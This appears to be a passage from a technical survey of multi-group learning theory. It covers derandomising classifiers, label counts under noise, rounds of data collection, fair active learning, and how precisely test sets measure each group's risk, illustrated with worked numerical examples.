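These algorithms return a list of classifiers to choose from at random. The guarantee bounds each group's expected risk over that choice. Haghtalab and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that the expected value of the worst-group risk is low, but their argument supports only the weaker one.

Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, show how much higher the worst-group error can be with a single classifier than with a random choice among several. Suppose there are 20 groups and 20 classifiers, and each classifier is wrong about everyone in a different group and right about everyone else. Choosing a classifier uniformly at random for each prediction gives every group an expected error of 5%, but using the same classifier for every prediction gives one group an error of 100%.

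Choosing a classifier again for each person avoids this, but causes other problems when the decisions affect people's lives. Two loan applicants with identical files can get different answers, and any reason the lender gives the rejected applicant would apply equally to the other. A rejected applicant could also reapply until a favourable classifier came up. The 5% error rate applies to the group, so it does not help the lender justify an individual decision.

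For a convex loss, the learner can average the models' parameters, as in Abernethy and colleagues' gradient method, and does not need a random classifier. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a guarantee for a single averaged model, with a label count that depends on the size of the parameter space and on k ln(k/δ). The result applies to logistic regression, provided that the learner measures risk by log loss.

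Otherwise, the learner can take a majority vote. When the vote is wrong about someone, at least half of the classifiers are wrong, so the vote's risk on any group is at most twice the expected risk of a random choice. In the 20-group example, the vote is right about everyone. In the worst case, however, the vote can nearly double the risk. If 51% of the classifiers are wrong about everyone in a group and the rest are right, the risk on that group rises from 51% to 100%. In the two-Gaussian example, where OPT is 10.3%, the bound is 20.6% plus a small term.

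Requiring a single classifier from the original class can eliminate the saving in labels. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* proves that, for some problems, finding such a classifier takes at least on the order of dk/ε² labels, as many as sampling each group separately. A deterministic classifier that matches the adaptive label count in general must therefore come from outside the class, as a majority vote can.

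### When a deterministic classifier is possible

Finding a deterministic classifier within ε of OPT can be computationally hard, even when the classifier need not belong to the class. Larsen and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find one unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the learner knows every group's distribution exactly, so more labels would not help.

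The proof starts with a collection of overlapping sets, each containing several types of applicant. Each set defines two groups with the same mix of applicants, one in which everyone repays and one in which everyone defaults. Any classifier's error rates on the two groups add up to 100%, so the best possible worst-group risk is 50%, which a classifier can achieve by tossing a coin for each applicant. A deterministic classifier achieves it only by approving exactly half of every set. When there are many overlapping sets, deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard.

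The proof relies on groups that disagree about the correct label for people with the same features. Larsen and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if the groups are label-consistent, meaning that people with the same features have the same chance of each label in every group. Their method turns a random classifier into a deterministic one:

1. Run any of the randomised algorithms with half the target excess risk.
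2. Buy about 1/ε² further labels from each group, ignoring logarithms.
3. If a combination of features has a clear majority label in a group's new data, always predict that label. With k = 20, ε = δ = 0.05 and the method's constant set to 1, a combination seen 100 times needs a split of about 65 to 35.
4. For every other combination, choose a classifier from the list at random once, and keep its answer permanently.

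The remaining combinations are either rare or have nearly evenly split labels, so each permanent choice has little effect on a group's risk, and the effects of lucky and unlucky choices nearly cancel within every group. The extra labels number about k/ε², which doesn't change the order of the total. The proof assumes a finite number of feature combinations, which holds for any data stored on a computer. A short formula can replace the table of stored choices.

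Label consistency is a strong condition for protected groups. The earlier credit example violates it, because an applicant who scores 0.5 repays if they belong to group A and defaults if they belong to group B. The two-Gaussian groups also violate it. When the condition holds, predicting the more common label for each combination of features is best for every group, so a trade-off arises only if the class of classifiers is too simple to contain that rule. Adding group membership to the features would guarantee the condition, but a lender may not be allowed to use that feature.

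The method also removes only part of the objection to random decisions. Identical files now always get the same answer, but two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar can get opposite answers because of a random choice made during training.

Larsen and colleagues leave open whether, without label consistency, a slow algorithm could produce a deterministic classifier from about (d + k)/ε² labels. Later work has found deterministic methods for related problems. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a deterministic learner for groups defined by features within a single population, where label consistency is automatic. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) studies deterministic predictors whose stated probabilities match the true frequencies within groups, and still cites the hardness result for the general problem considered here.

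### When the labels are only moderately noisy

The (d + k)/ε² count allows for the worst kinds of label noise. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on any group, about (d + k)/ε labels are enough, which is 1,400 in the running calculation. The noise in real labels usually falls between these extremes. In February 2026, Hanashiro and colleagues asked whether the faster rate still holds under the noise condition introduced with the regret target, where the best classifier is the same for every group and always clearly better than a coin toss.

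For a single group it does: about d/ε labels are enough. For several groups it does not, even though the learner may return a different classifier for each. With a known noise rate of 25% in every group, only the first two terms of their earlier bound remain, and the number of labels needed is of order

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε),

ignoring logarithms. In the running calculation this gives 1,000 + 20 × 400 = 9,000, between the 1,400 for perfect labels and the 28,000 for the worst case. These figures again show only the growth. The formal lower bound assumes that d and 1/ε are both at least 40 million.

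The fast rate does apply to the first term, which comes from learning the shared rule. Suppose the best classifier has an error of 25%, and a second classifier disagrees with it about 1% of people. If the best classifier is right in three out of four of those disagreements, the second has an error of 25.5%. A learner that has both classifiers can compare them using only the people on whom they disagree. About 12 disagreements are enough to separate them by two standard errors, and finding 12 takes about 1,200 labels.

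The fast rate fails for the second term, the number of labels needed for checking. Training on a mixture guarantees a low average excess error, but the excess error on a particular group may still be high. Without a better classifier for comparison, the learner has to measure a classifier's error directly to find out whether it is 25% or 25.5% on one group. Label noise then no longer cancels out, and the same precision takes about 30,000 labels. The learner could instead train a good comparison classifier for that group, but this takes about d/ε labels from the group. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that every method needs the smaller of these two numbers of labels for essentially every group, because a problem in one group may not show up in the others' data.

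Their algorithm trains a classifier on an equal mixture of all the groups, tests it on each, and assigns it to the groups where it passes, which are at least half of them. It then repeats the process with the remaining groups, so 20 groups take at most five rounds. When the target is the lowest possible worst-group risk, OPT, the algorithm can run without being given that value in advance, and testing takes about k(ε + OPT)/ε² labels. For 20 groups and ε = 0.05, this comes to 2,400 labels if OPT is 25% and 480 if it is 1%, so the number of labels is close to that of the faster rate when the labels are almost clean.

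A hospital that knows each patient's group could use the resulting set of classifiers, but a lender that must apply one rule to everybody would need a single classifier. Hanashiro and colleagues leave open whether one can be learned from as few labels.

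## Choosing how many rounds of collection to run

Many of the sampling rules described so far buy one or two labels at a time and use each result to choose the next group. Real projects usually buy labels in rounds, where the learner chooses every request before seeing any of that round's labels.

Starting a round takes time and money, whatever its size. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), Lucas, Acuna and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where each collection period means managing a fleet of drivers. But a learner that buys all its labels in one round has to guess which groups are hard to classify. A method's round complexity is the number of rounds it needs, and the sample-adaptivity trade-off is between using fewer rounds and using fewer labels.

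### An example with three levels of difficulty

Suppose there are 100 groups. One needs d labels, ten need d/10 and 89 need d/100. The learner doesn't know which is which, and labels from one group reveal nothing about the others. In their 2025 paper on this trade-off, Haghtalab and colleagues show how a learner with three rounds can handle such a problem. Ignoring constants, the steps are:

1. Buy d/100 labels from every group. This is enough for the 89 easiest and shows that the other 11 need more.
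2. Buy d/10 labels from each of those 11. This is enough for ten of them.
3. Buy d labels from the last group.

A learner with two rounds has to skip one of the first two steps. The table shows the effect of skipping each one when d = 1,000.

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds | 100 × 10 | 11 × 100 | 1 × 1,000 | **3,100** |
| Two rounds, skipping step 1 | 100 × 100 | 1 × 1,000 | | 11,000 |
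| Two rounds, skipping step 2 | 100 × 10 | 11 × 1,000 | | 12,000 |
| One round | 100 × 1,000 | | | 100,000 |

Adding a second round saves 89,000 labels, and adding a third saves another 7,900. A learner who knew every group's difficulty in advance would need only 2,890 labels and one round, so good information about difficulty from an earlier dataset can replace the extra rounds.

In the formal version, each case is a string of zeros and ones, and its label depends on whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even. Every case in a group is a combination of a few basic cases, and the number of basic cases is the group's difficulty. The learner can infer the label of any combination of cases it has already seen, but can only guess the rest. With far fewer than d/10 labels, it cannot distinguish a group of difficulty d/10 from one of difficulty d, because in both groups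 almost no new case is a combination of earlier ones. Real groups usually have more in common than these, so the disadvantage of using fewer rounds should usually be smaller.

### Upper and lower bounds for r rounds

The lower bound for r rounds uses r + 1 levels of difficulty. Each level is k^(1/r) times as hard as the one below and has fewer groups by the same factor. A learner with r rounds must skip a level, which multiplies the number of labels it needs by about k^(1/r).

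Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, even if some classifier in the class is perfect on every group, an r-round method can need on the order of k^(1/r) × d/ε labels. They also give a method that needs at most k^(2/r) × d/ε + k/ε. Both bounds omit logarithms and factors of r, and the lower bound assumes that d is somewhat larger than k. For 100 groups, the multiples of d/ε are as follows.

| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
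|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 (sampling each group separately) |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 10 (special three-round method) |
| 4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

With two rounds, the upper bound is no better than separate sampling, so these results don't settle how much a second round saves in general.

The upper bound comes from boosting, which trains a series of classifiers, each focused on the earlier ones' failures. Here a failure is a whole group whose error is too high.

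1. Give every group the same weight.
2. In one batch, buy training examples from the weighted mixture and a fixed number of test examples from every group.
3. Train a classifier and test it on each group. A group fails if its measured error is above a threshold.
4. Raise the weights of the groups that failed, lower the others, and return to step 2.
5. After r rounds, combine the classifiers by majority vote.

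If a classifier has a low average error on the mixture, the groups it fails can hold only a small share, p, of the weight. Boosting theory limits the share of groups on which half or more of the classifiers fail to about (4p)^(r/2) after r rounds. With k groups, there are no such groups once this limit is below 1/k. For 100 groups, p must be about 1/40 with four rounds and 1/400 with two. Making p ten times smaller takes about ten times as many training labels, so using fewer rounds takes more labels in total.

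The special three-round method chooses its mixtures differently. The second classifier trains half on groups the first one failed on and half on groups it passed. The third trains on the groups that exactly one of the first two failed on. If each classifier fails on at most a share p of its mixture, the majority vote has more than twice the threshold error on at most 3p² − 2p³ of the groups, or about 0.7% when p = 1/20.

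### When no classifier is perfect

The method in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* needs close to the fewest labels possible, on the order of (d + k)/ε², but it collects new examples at every step. With k = 100 groups and ε = 0.05, it takes about 1,840 steps. Haghtalab and colleagues changed the method to collect examples in advance, which cuts the number of rounds to about √k, or 10 here, and keeps the label count near its optimum.

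Their version gives each group a cap, c_g, and keeps a stock of labels proportional to it. At each purchase, the learner sets every cap to C times the group's highest weight so far, where C is a fixed number. It also buys the comparison examples for all the remaining steps. It can then keep retraining and changing the weights without buying anything, as long as

w₁²/c₁ + … + w_k²/c_k ≤ 1.

This condition keeps the variance of the weighted average loss low. With 100 groups and C = 4, every cap starts at 0.04. If one group's weight rises while the others share the rest equally, that weight can go from 0.01 to about 0.18 before the learner has to buy more labels. Under a simpler rule, the learner would buy whenever any weight passes its cap, which here happens at 0.04. The bound for the simpler rule is about k ln(k) rounds.

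A larger C means collecting more labels in advance and running fewer rounds. Quadrupling the labels roughly halves the bound on the number of rounds. Again, these bounds show only how quantities grow, because the proof's hidden factor includes the eighth power of ln(k/ε), which is about 11 million in this example.

### Why better methods may still exist

Haghtalab and colleagues isolate the number of rounds in an abstract problem called optimisation via on-demand sampling. For any group weights w, let f(w) be the lowest average risk a classifier can reach when the groups are mixed in those proportions. The adversary chooses weights to maximise f. In the abstract problem, f can be any concave function, and the learner can look up its value and slope only at weights within the current caps. Raising the caps starts a new round, and the sum of the caps represents the number of labels.

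The lower bound uses a function with a hidden chain of important groups. Each lookup reveals one of them, and the learner can see the next only after raising the caps on all the earlier ones. Guessing several at once would require high caps on many groups, and therefore many labels. If the total number of labels stays small, the learner discovers at most about two new groups per round on average. Under the variance condition, the number of rounds must therefore grow at least as fast as k^(1/4) when ε is at most 1/(2k), and at least as fast as √k when ε is exponentially small. For 100 groups, even the k^(1/4) bound requires a target ε of 0.005 or less.

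This limit applies to methods that use labels only to train on weighted mixtures and to measure each classifier's loss on each group. It may not apply to methods that also use labels in other ways. Peng's method, for example, also uses them to narrow down the class of classifiers, although its current version takes many rounds. Nobody knows whether any method can achieve the optimal label count with a number of rounds that grows only like a power of ln(k/ε). When label noise is bounded and each group can have its own classifier, the halving method of Hanashiro and colleagues takes log₂(k) rounds, or seven for 100 groups.

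### Experiments with batches

In *Slice Tuner*, Tae and Whang (2020) compared spending a budget all at once with spending it over several rounds. Their program fits a learning curve for each group, then calculates how much data to buy for each, balancing average loss against the gaps between groups. With several rounds, it refits the curves after each one. They simulated purchases on three datasets and paid online workers to find new photographs for the face dataset. In the table, the gap is the largest difference between one group's loss and the overall loss.

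| Data | Rounds | Average loss | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 groups | Before buying | 0.423 | 0.617 |
| | 1 | 0.327 | 0.542 |
| | 4 | 0.302 | 0.319 |
| | 9 | **0.300** | **0.313** |
| Clothing and digits, 20 groups | Before buying | 0.299 | 0.691 |
| | 1 | 0.266 | 1.169 |
| | 5 | 0.227 | **0.398** |
| | 10 | **0.223** | 0.489 |
| Faces, 8 groups | Before buying | 0.590 | 0.207 |
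| | 1 | 0.578 | 0.197 |
| | 2 | **0.572** | **0.184** |
| Census incomes, 4 groups | Before buying | 0.264 | 0.168 |
| | 1 | 0.253 | 0.150 |
| | 3 | **0.251** | **0.144** |

Four or five rounds brought nearly all the benefit. On the clothing and digits data, buying everything at once widened the largest gap. On the clothing data, the single purchase bought 2,203 of its 6,000 labels for one group, while the plans with more rounds bought between 1,239 and 1,495 for it. Buying too few labels for a group in an early round is easier to fix than buying too many, because unspent money can still go to any group but labels can't be returned.

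Buying examples from one group also changed the loss for other groups. When Tae and Whang added only photographs of white men, the loss fell for white women and rose for most other groups, and these effects grew with the imbalance. They therefore limited how much the ratio of the largest group's size to the smallest's could change in one round. For example, suppose two groups have 10 examples each and the calculated purchases are 10 and 40 more. Buying them all would raise the ratio from 1 to 2.5. If the ratio can change by at most 1, the learner buys 5 and 20 instead, then refits the curves.

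The program did better than equal sampling even when it started with 30 training examples per group. But every experiment also used 500 comparison examples per group, which did not count towards the budget and added 5,000 labels for the ten clothing groups.

Lucas and colleagues studied how much data a model needs to reach a target accuracy, but not how to divide that data between groups. They simulated data purchases for several image tasks. On the photograph dataset ImageNet, they started with 10% of the data and used a power law to plan further purchases. For the target accuracy with the worst results, one round of collection brought the total to 43% of the data the model needed, three rounds to 77% and five to 85%.

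Aiming slightly above the target, by an amount tuned on another dataset, fixed the shortfall but was risky with a single round. In one road-scene task, the learner collected at least 24 times as much data as necessary with one round, while the smallest excess with five rounds was 7%. Lucas and colleagues recommend planning for up to five rounds.

### Planning two to five rounds

Another round is worth running if it is likely to save more in labels than it costs to start. With few groups there is less to save, so two or three rounds will often be enough. Five rounds make more sense when there are dozens of groups or the forecasts are poor.

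The pilot should be larger when fewer rounds follow it, because there are fewer chances to correct its forecasts. On ImageNet, a power law fitted to 10% of the data typically missed later accuracies by 24 percentage points, while a fit to 20% missed by 10 points and a fit to half missed by 5. No theorem gives the best sizes, but these are reasonable starting points for a budget of 10,000 labels.

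| Rounds | Labels in each round | Growth of the total per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,300, then 6,700 | about 3 times |
| 3 | 2,000, then 2,500, then 5,500 | about 2.2 times |
| 5 | 1,000, then 800, 1,400, 2,400 and 4,400 | about 1.8 times |

These sizes may need adjusting, because the pilot must be large enough to compare the groups but small enough not to oversample any of them. If four groups split 1,000 pilot labels evenly and half of those labels are used for comparison, an error rate near 10% has a standard error of 2.7 points in each group. With 40 groups, the standard error is nearly 9 points, so the learner needs a larger pilot or fewer groups. An evenly divided pilot also sets a minimum share for every group, as random exploration does. In the two-Gaussian example, the easier group's fair share is 0.2, so a pilot that uses more than 40% of the budget buys too many labels from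 that group, and reweighting can correct the balance but not recover the money spent on the extra labels.

After the pilot, the learner should identify which groups could still have the highest risk. If two groups have 125 comparison examples each, measured errors of 10% and 15% are too close to rule out either one. The second round should therefore sample both, with a limit on how much each group's share of the labels can change.

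After each middle round, the learner should retrain and measure the risk of every group again, including those that received no new labels, because the shared boundary may have shifted in a way that raises their risk. It should then try reweighting the existing data. If that lowers the worst-group risk enough, the learner can skip the next purchase. Otherwise, it should refit the learning curves and buy labels for the groups that still need them. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) chooses the size of each order by minimising the future cost of collection, and also covers projects that draw on several datasets.

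The last round needs more caution because no later round can correct its mistakes. If either of two groups could still be the worst off, dividing the labels between them is safer than giving them all to one. To estimate how many labels a group needs, Lucas and colleagues suggest fitting several kinds of curve and using the lowest and highest forecasts as a range. In image classification, the range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time. In three-dimensional object detection, it ran from about half to about 30 times the true requirement, which is too wide to decide how many labels to order.

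## Choosing which members of a group to label

In the request model so far, the learner names a group and receives a random labelled member of it. In many projects, however, the learner has people's features before paying for any labels. A lender has a file on every past applicant, and a city with lead pipes may have records on every home. Active learning uses those features to choose whose label to buy, while passive learning labels people at random. The theory assumes that unlabelled data is free and practically unlimited. To choose within groups, the learner also needs the protected attribute of everyone it considers, including people it never labels.

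### Where the remaining classifiers disagree

Suppose credit scores in one group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone above some unknown cut-off repays. The learner buys the label of someone who scores 0.5. If that person repaid, the cut-off is lower, so the learner next buys the label of someone who scores 0.25. Each label halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so seven labels narrow it to 1/128. A learner that labels people at random needs about 250 labels to narrow it that far.

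One wrong label would send this search into the wrong half. More robust methods keep a set of candidate classifiers, any of which could still be the best, and find the people about whom at least two candidates disagree. These people form the disagreement region. If the candidates are all the cut-offs from 0.4 to 0.6, the region consists of people who score between 0.4 and 0.6. All the candidates make the same prediction for anyone outside the region, so those people's labels can't show which candidate is more accurate on this group.

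The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the candidates get closer to the best classifier. Among the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the group, let D(r) be the share of the group about whom at least two disagree. Then θ is the largest value of D(r)/r over all r above a small minimum. If the best cut-off is 0.5, the cut-offs within r of it run from 0.5 − r to 0.5 + r and disagree about a share 2r of the group, so θ = 2.

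Some classes of classifiers have a much larger disagreement coefficient. Suppose applicants come in 100 equally common types, the best classifier approves everyone, and the class also contains, for each type, a classifier that rejects only that type. Each of these differs from the best classifier on only 1% of applicants, but for every applicant, one of them disagrees with the best classifier, so θ = 100. The learner has to check every type, so choosing whom to label saves little.

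### When one classifier is nearly perfect

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, extend this idea to k groups that share a classifier. Let ν be the best achievable worst-group error, which the section on games called OPT. If ν is at most about ε/100, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the whole class as candidates and a tolerance of 1/2.
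2. Run the passive method of Blum and colleagues, which asks for random members of various mixtures of groups. If the candidates disagree about a person, buy the label. If they agree, use their shared prediction as the label.
3. When the passive method finds a classifier whose error on these labels is within the tolerance for every group, keep only the candidates that differ from it on at most twice the tolerance in every group.
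4. Halve the tolerance and return to step 2. Stop after the round with a tolerance of ε/4 or less, and return any remaining candidate.

(Zhang and Zhou stop at ε, but their proof places the remaining candidates only within four times the tolerance of the best classifier, so it needs two more rounds.)

The shared predictions are safe to use because, with high probability, the best classifier is always among the candidates. Each shared prediction then matches the best classifier's, even if it is wrong about the person.

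Halving the tolerance doubles the number of people the passive method requires but roughly halves the share of them in the disagreement region, so each round uses about the same number of labels. The total is of order θ(d + k) ln(1/ε). With d = 50, k = 20, ε = 0.05 and θ = 2, that is about 420 labels, compared with 1,400 for passive learning. Zhang and Zhou also considered pooling the groups equally and running an ordinary single-group method with a stricter target of ε/k. They show that the pooled data can have a coefficient k times as large as any single group's, which can cancel the reduction in labels.

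### When every classifier makes mistakes

When ν is higher, labels from the disagreement region are no longer enough. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows why with two classifiers, f and h, that disagree on half of each group.

| Classifier and group | Error where they disagree | Error where they agree | Error on the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, group 1 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
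| f, group 2 | 33.3% | 50% | **41.7%** |
| h, group 1 | 34% | 0% | 17% |
| h, group 2 | 0% | 50% | **25%** |

On the examples where f and h disagree, f has a slightly lower worst-group error, 33.3% against 34%. Over all the examples in each group, h's worst-group error is lower by nearly 17 percentage points. The errors that f and h share cancel out when the learner compares them on one group, but not when it has to work out which group is worst off.

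Rittler and Chaudhuri's solution is to estimate each group's error in two parts. In the disagreement region, the learner has to assess every candidate. In the rest of the group it needs to assess only one, because all the candidates make the same predictions there. Zhang and Zhou use the same division in their algorithm for larger ν:

1. Run the earlier algorithm with a target of 100ν, which leaves a set of candidates close to the best classifier.
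2. From each group, buy labels for about ν/ε² random people on whom the candidates agree.
3. Run the passive algorithm from *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*. When it asks for a member of a group, draw an unlabelled one. If the candidates disagree about that person, buy the label. Otherwise, supply a random example from that group's stock from step 2.

The number of labels is of order

θ(d + k)(ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) + kν/ε².

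The last term covers the labels used in step 2. An error rate near ν, measured on N people, has a standard error of about √(ν/N), so measuring it to within ε takes about ν/ε² labels in each of the k groups. Hanashiro and colleagues found a similar label requirement for checking in passive learning.

The table continues the calculation with d = 50, k = 20, ε = 0.05 and θ = 2. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, except for the ln(1/ε) in Zhang and Zhou's formulas. The passive column uses their refined bound, (d + k)(ν + ε)/ε².

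| Best worst-group error, ν | Passive | Zhang and Zhou | Rittler and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,800 | **960** | 16,000 |
| 0.2 | 7,000 | **4,300** | 76,000 |

Of the 4,300 labels in the bottom row, 1,600 are used for the measurements in step 2. Rittler and Chaudhuri's bound, the first for this problem, is much higher because it multiplies d by k, squares the coefficient, and includes k/ε² labels for measurement however small ν is. At ν = 0.05 it is lower than the general passive bound, (d + k)/ε², which gives 28,000 labels, but not lower than the refined passive bound.

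In this calculation, Zhang and Zhou's advantage disappears when the disagreement coefficient θ exceeds about 8.6 for ν = 0.05, or about 4 for ν = 0.2. For straight boundaries and features spread evenly over a sphere, θ grows like √d, which is about 7 here. The coefficient matters less with a single group. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) proved that the main term of the label count can always be smaller than in passive learning, by a factor proportional to the best classifier's error, and that this term doesn't depend on θ.

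The figures in the table also hold only if constants are ignored. As published, step 1 keeps every classifier that differs from its result on at most a fraction 200ν of each group. When ν is 0.005 or more, every classifier in the class meets this condition, so the step eliminates none. As in the passive case, using smaller constants would lose the guarantee. The learner would also need to know ν in advance, and could discard the best classifier if it used too low a value.

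### Whether the measuring cost is unavoidable

Zhang and Zhou prove that the kν/ε² term is unavoidable for any learner that must return one classifier from the class. Their construction again has two classifiers, f and h. With ν = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, f makes no mistakes on group 1 and h misclassifies 20% of it. On every other group, f misclassifies 16% and h misclassifies 6%, so f has the lower worst-group risk. But if f misclassifies 24% and h 14% on one of those other groups, h has the lower worst-group risk. The extra errors fall on people whom f and h classify alike, so the learner has to request labels for such people in every group that might have the higher error rates.

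This construction does not work against a learner that may choose between classifiers at random. If the learner uses f for a random third of people and h for the rest, its worst-group risk is 13.3% when no group is harder and 17.3% when one is. Both risks are lower than the better single classifier's, and the learner achieves them without requesting any labels. Zhang and Zhou leave open whether the term is necessary for learners that can return something other than a member of the class. The passive algorithm in their own step 3 returns a random choice among classifiers.

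The measuring cost also disappears if each group has a perfect classifier of its own, even when no shared classifier is perfect. This is true of the credit example, where the cut-offs are 0.4 for group A and 0.6 for group B. For such problems, Rittler and Chaudhuri learn each group's classifier actively, use it to label a large sample of the group for free, and train the shared classifier on those labels. With seven purchased labels per group, the learner could locate both cut-offs to within 0.01 and then calculate that 0.5 is the best compromise.

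If the groups' own classifiers make mistakes, the generated labels hide each group's noise, so a noisy group looks easier to classify than it is. Rittler and Chaudhuri prove that the final classifier's worst-group risk is still at most ν + ε plus twice the largest of the groups' individual minimum risks. For the two Gaussian groups, this bound is 10.3% + 2 × 7.9% = 26.1%, plus ε.

### Scoring people for informativeness and fairness

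Most practical methods give every unlabelled person a score and buy the label with the highest one. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2020), in *Fair Active Learning*, proposed an early form of this:

α × uncertainty + (1 − α) × expected fall in unfairness.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the current prediction, which is highest when the model gives each label a 50% chance. Unfairness is a violation of demographic parity, the requirement that the classifier accept every group at the same rate.

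The label isn't known yet, so the learner retrains the model once for each possible label and averages the results, weighting each by the model's predicted probability of that label. Suppose the acceptance rates of two groups differ by 10 percentage points, and the model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying. If adding the applicant as a repayer would make the gap 8 points, and adding them as a defaulter would make it 12, the expected gap is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 12 = 9.2 points, which is an expected fall of 0.8 points.

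This takes a lot of computation. On COMPAS, the pool had about 3,500 people, so each purchase would take about 7,000 rounds of training. A nested version first picks the people whose labels are most uncertain, for example 64 of them, and calculates the expected unfairness only for those.

Anahideh and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, using race as the protected attribute in COMPAS and sex in the Adult census data. They obtained up to 200 labels in each of 30 random splits. Their method reduced unfairness substantially compared with random and uncertainty-based selection, at similar accuracy. The lowest unfairness came from a variant that duplicates an example in the training set when its label reduces unfairness.

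Demographic parity is a very different target from worst-group risk. If half of each group would repay a loan, a lender could approve exactly the people in group A who would repay and exactly the people in group B who would not. Acceptance rates would be equal, but the error would be 0% on A and 100% on B. Anahideh and colleagues also extend the score to equalised odds, which requires equal acceptance rates among people with the same true label. Equalised odds rules out this example but still permits levelling down.

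Later methods also mostly target differences between groups. *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) minimises overall error while limiting violations of a chosen group-fairness measure. *Falcon* (2024) chooses labels to maximise a group-fairness measure on a separate labelled validation set.

*FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) targets fairness between individuals, meaning that two people with the same permitted features should get the same prediction whatever their groups. Its score rewards information about the outcome and subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for coupling, which occurs when data would teach a model to treat a person's group as relevant. A second kind of penalty discourages data that reveal which group a person belongs to, and a third combines the two. The learner observes a person's group only after buying the label, so the method cannot target a particular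 group for labelling.

The tests used synthetic data, census incomes with sex as the protected attribute, and student graduation data with gender as the protected attribute. The learner acquired 200 labels for the synthetic data and 400 for each of the other datasets. In the table, sensitivity is the average change in a model's predicted probability when a person's recorded group is switched.

| Selection | Synthetic: accuracy / sensitivity | Census: accuracy / sensitivity | Students: accuracy / sensitivity |
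|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.9% / 0.200 | 82.9% / 0.059 | 81.9% / 0.029 |
| Information only | 72.7% / 0.193 | 83.8% / 0.073 | 82.7% / 0.026 |
| Coupling penalty, β = 1 | 70.8% / 0.124 | 80.1% / 0.042 | 79.8% / 0.019 |
| Coupling penalty, β = 10 | 67.3% / 0.083 | 74.1% / 0.033 | 71.7% / 0.014 |

The penalty reduced sensitivity on all three datasets, but with β = 10, accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with random selection. Some of the reduction in sensitivity comes from the model being weaker. Compared with random samples that gave the same accuracy, the largest reductions were 17%, 26% and 33%. On the synthetic data, the reduction persisted when Hedman and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on the same labels.

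A learner who wants demographic parity might do better with plain uncertainty sampling than with the coupling penalty. On the census data, uncertainty sampling left a gap of 18.1 points between the groups' average predictions, with 84.1% accuracy, while the coupling penalty with β = 10 left a gap of 17.1 points, with 74.1% accuracy. These accuracies are for the whole test population, so they don't measure accuracy for the worst-off group.

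For the risk target, a learner could use one of the earlier sampling rules to choose a group and then label the most informative member of that group. The guarantees for those rules would not cover this combination, because they assume that each new example is drawn at random from its group.

### Why chosen labels cannot form a comparison set

Active learning concentrates on people who are hard to classify, so the people it labels do not represent their group. Suppose a tenth of each group lies near the decision boundary. The classifier misclassifies 30% of those people in group A and 20% in group B. Among everyone else, it misclassifies 2% of A and 10% of B. Its true error is therefore 4.8% on A and 11% on B. If the learner measures error only on the people it chose near the boundary, A appears to have the higher error, and the next labels go to A when they should go to B.

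The bias can also hide errors. Suppose the model predicts that applicants who score below 0.1 will almost certainly default, but they usually repay because they have income missing from their files. Selecting by uncertainty never picks these applicants, so training never corrects the error. Rittler and Chaudhuri call this problem sampling bias. Their two-part estimate avoids it by sampling people at random both inside and outside the disagreement region and weighting the two results by each region's share of the group.

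Anahideh and colleagues measure demographic parity on the original unlabelled pool, since acceptance rates do not depend on true labels. For equalised odds, they label a small random subset before active selection begins. A learner with the risk target also needs a random comparison set from every group, and active selection does not reduce the number of labels this set requires. Measuring an error of 20% to within 5 points takes about 250 labels per group, or 5,000 for 20 groups. In the example with ν = 0.2, adding these labels raises the active total from 4,300 to 9,300 and the passive total from 7,000 to 12,000, so active selection saves about 23% of the labels instead of 39%.

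## Checking the classifier and recognising failure

When the training budget runs out, the learner has a classifier and an estimate of its risk on each group. Those estimates come from the comparison set, which the learner has already used to choose which groups to buy labels from. To find out how well the classifier performs, the learner therefore needs a test set of labelled people, drawn at random from each group, whose data was not used to train the classifier or to choose groups.

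### How precisely a test set measures risk

An error rate r measured on N random people has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/N), and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. With 200 test labels and an error rate of 10%, the interval extends about four percentage points each way, so the true risk could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. Halving the interval takes 800 labels, and narrowing it to one point each way takes about 3,500.

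The formula assumes random selection. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using people's ratings of chatbot responses. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to enter the sample, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimates stayed biased as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. A lender that tests its classifier only on disputed decisions would have the same problem.

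### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose a classifier's true risk is 10% on each of two groups, and each group's measured risk is independently 8% or 12% with equal probability. The higher measurement is 8% in one case out of four and 12% in the other three, so it averages 11%. It overstates the risk on average, even though each group's estimate is right on average, because taking the maximum tends to select an overestimate.

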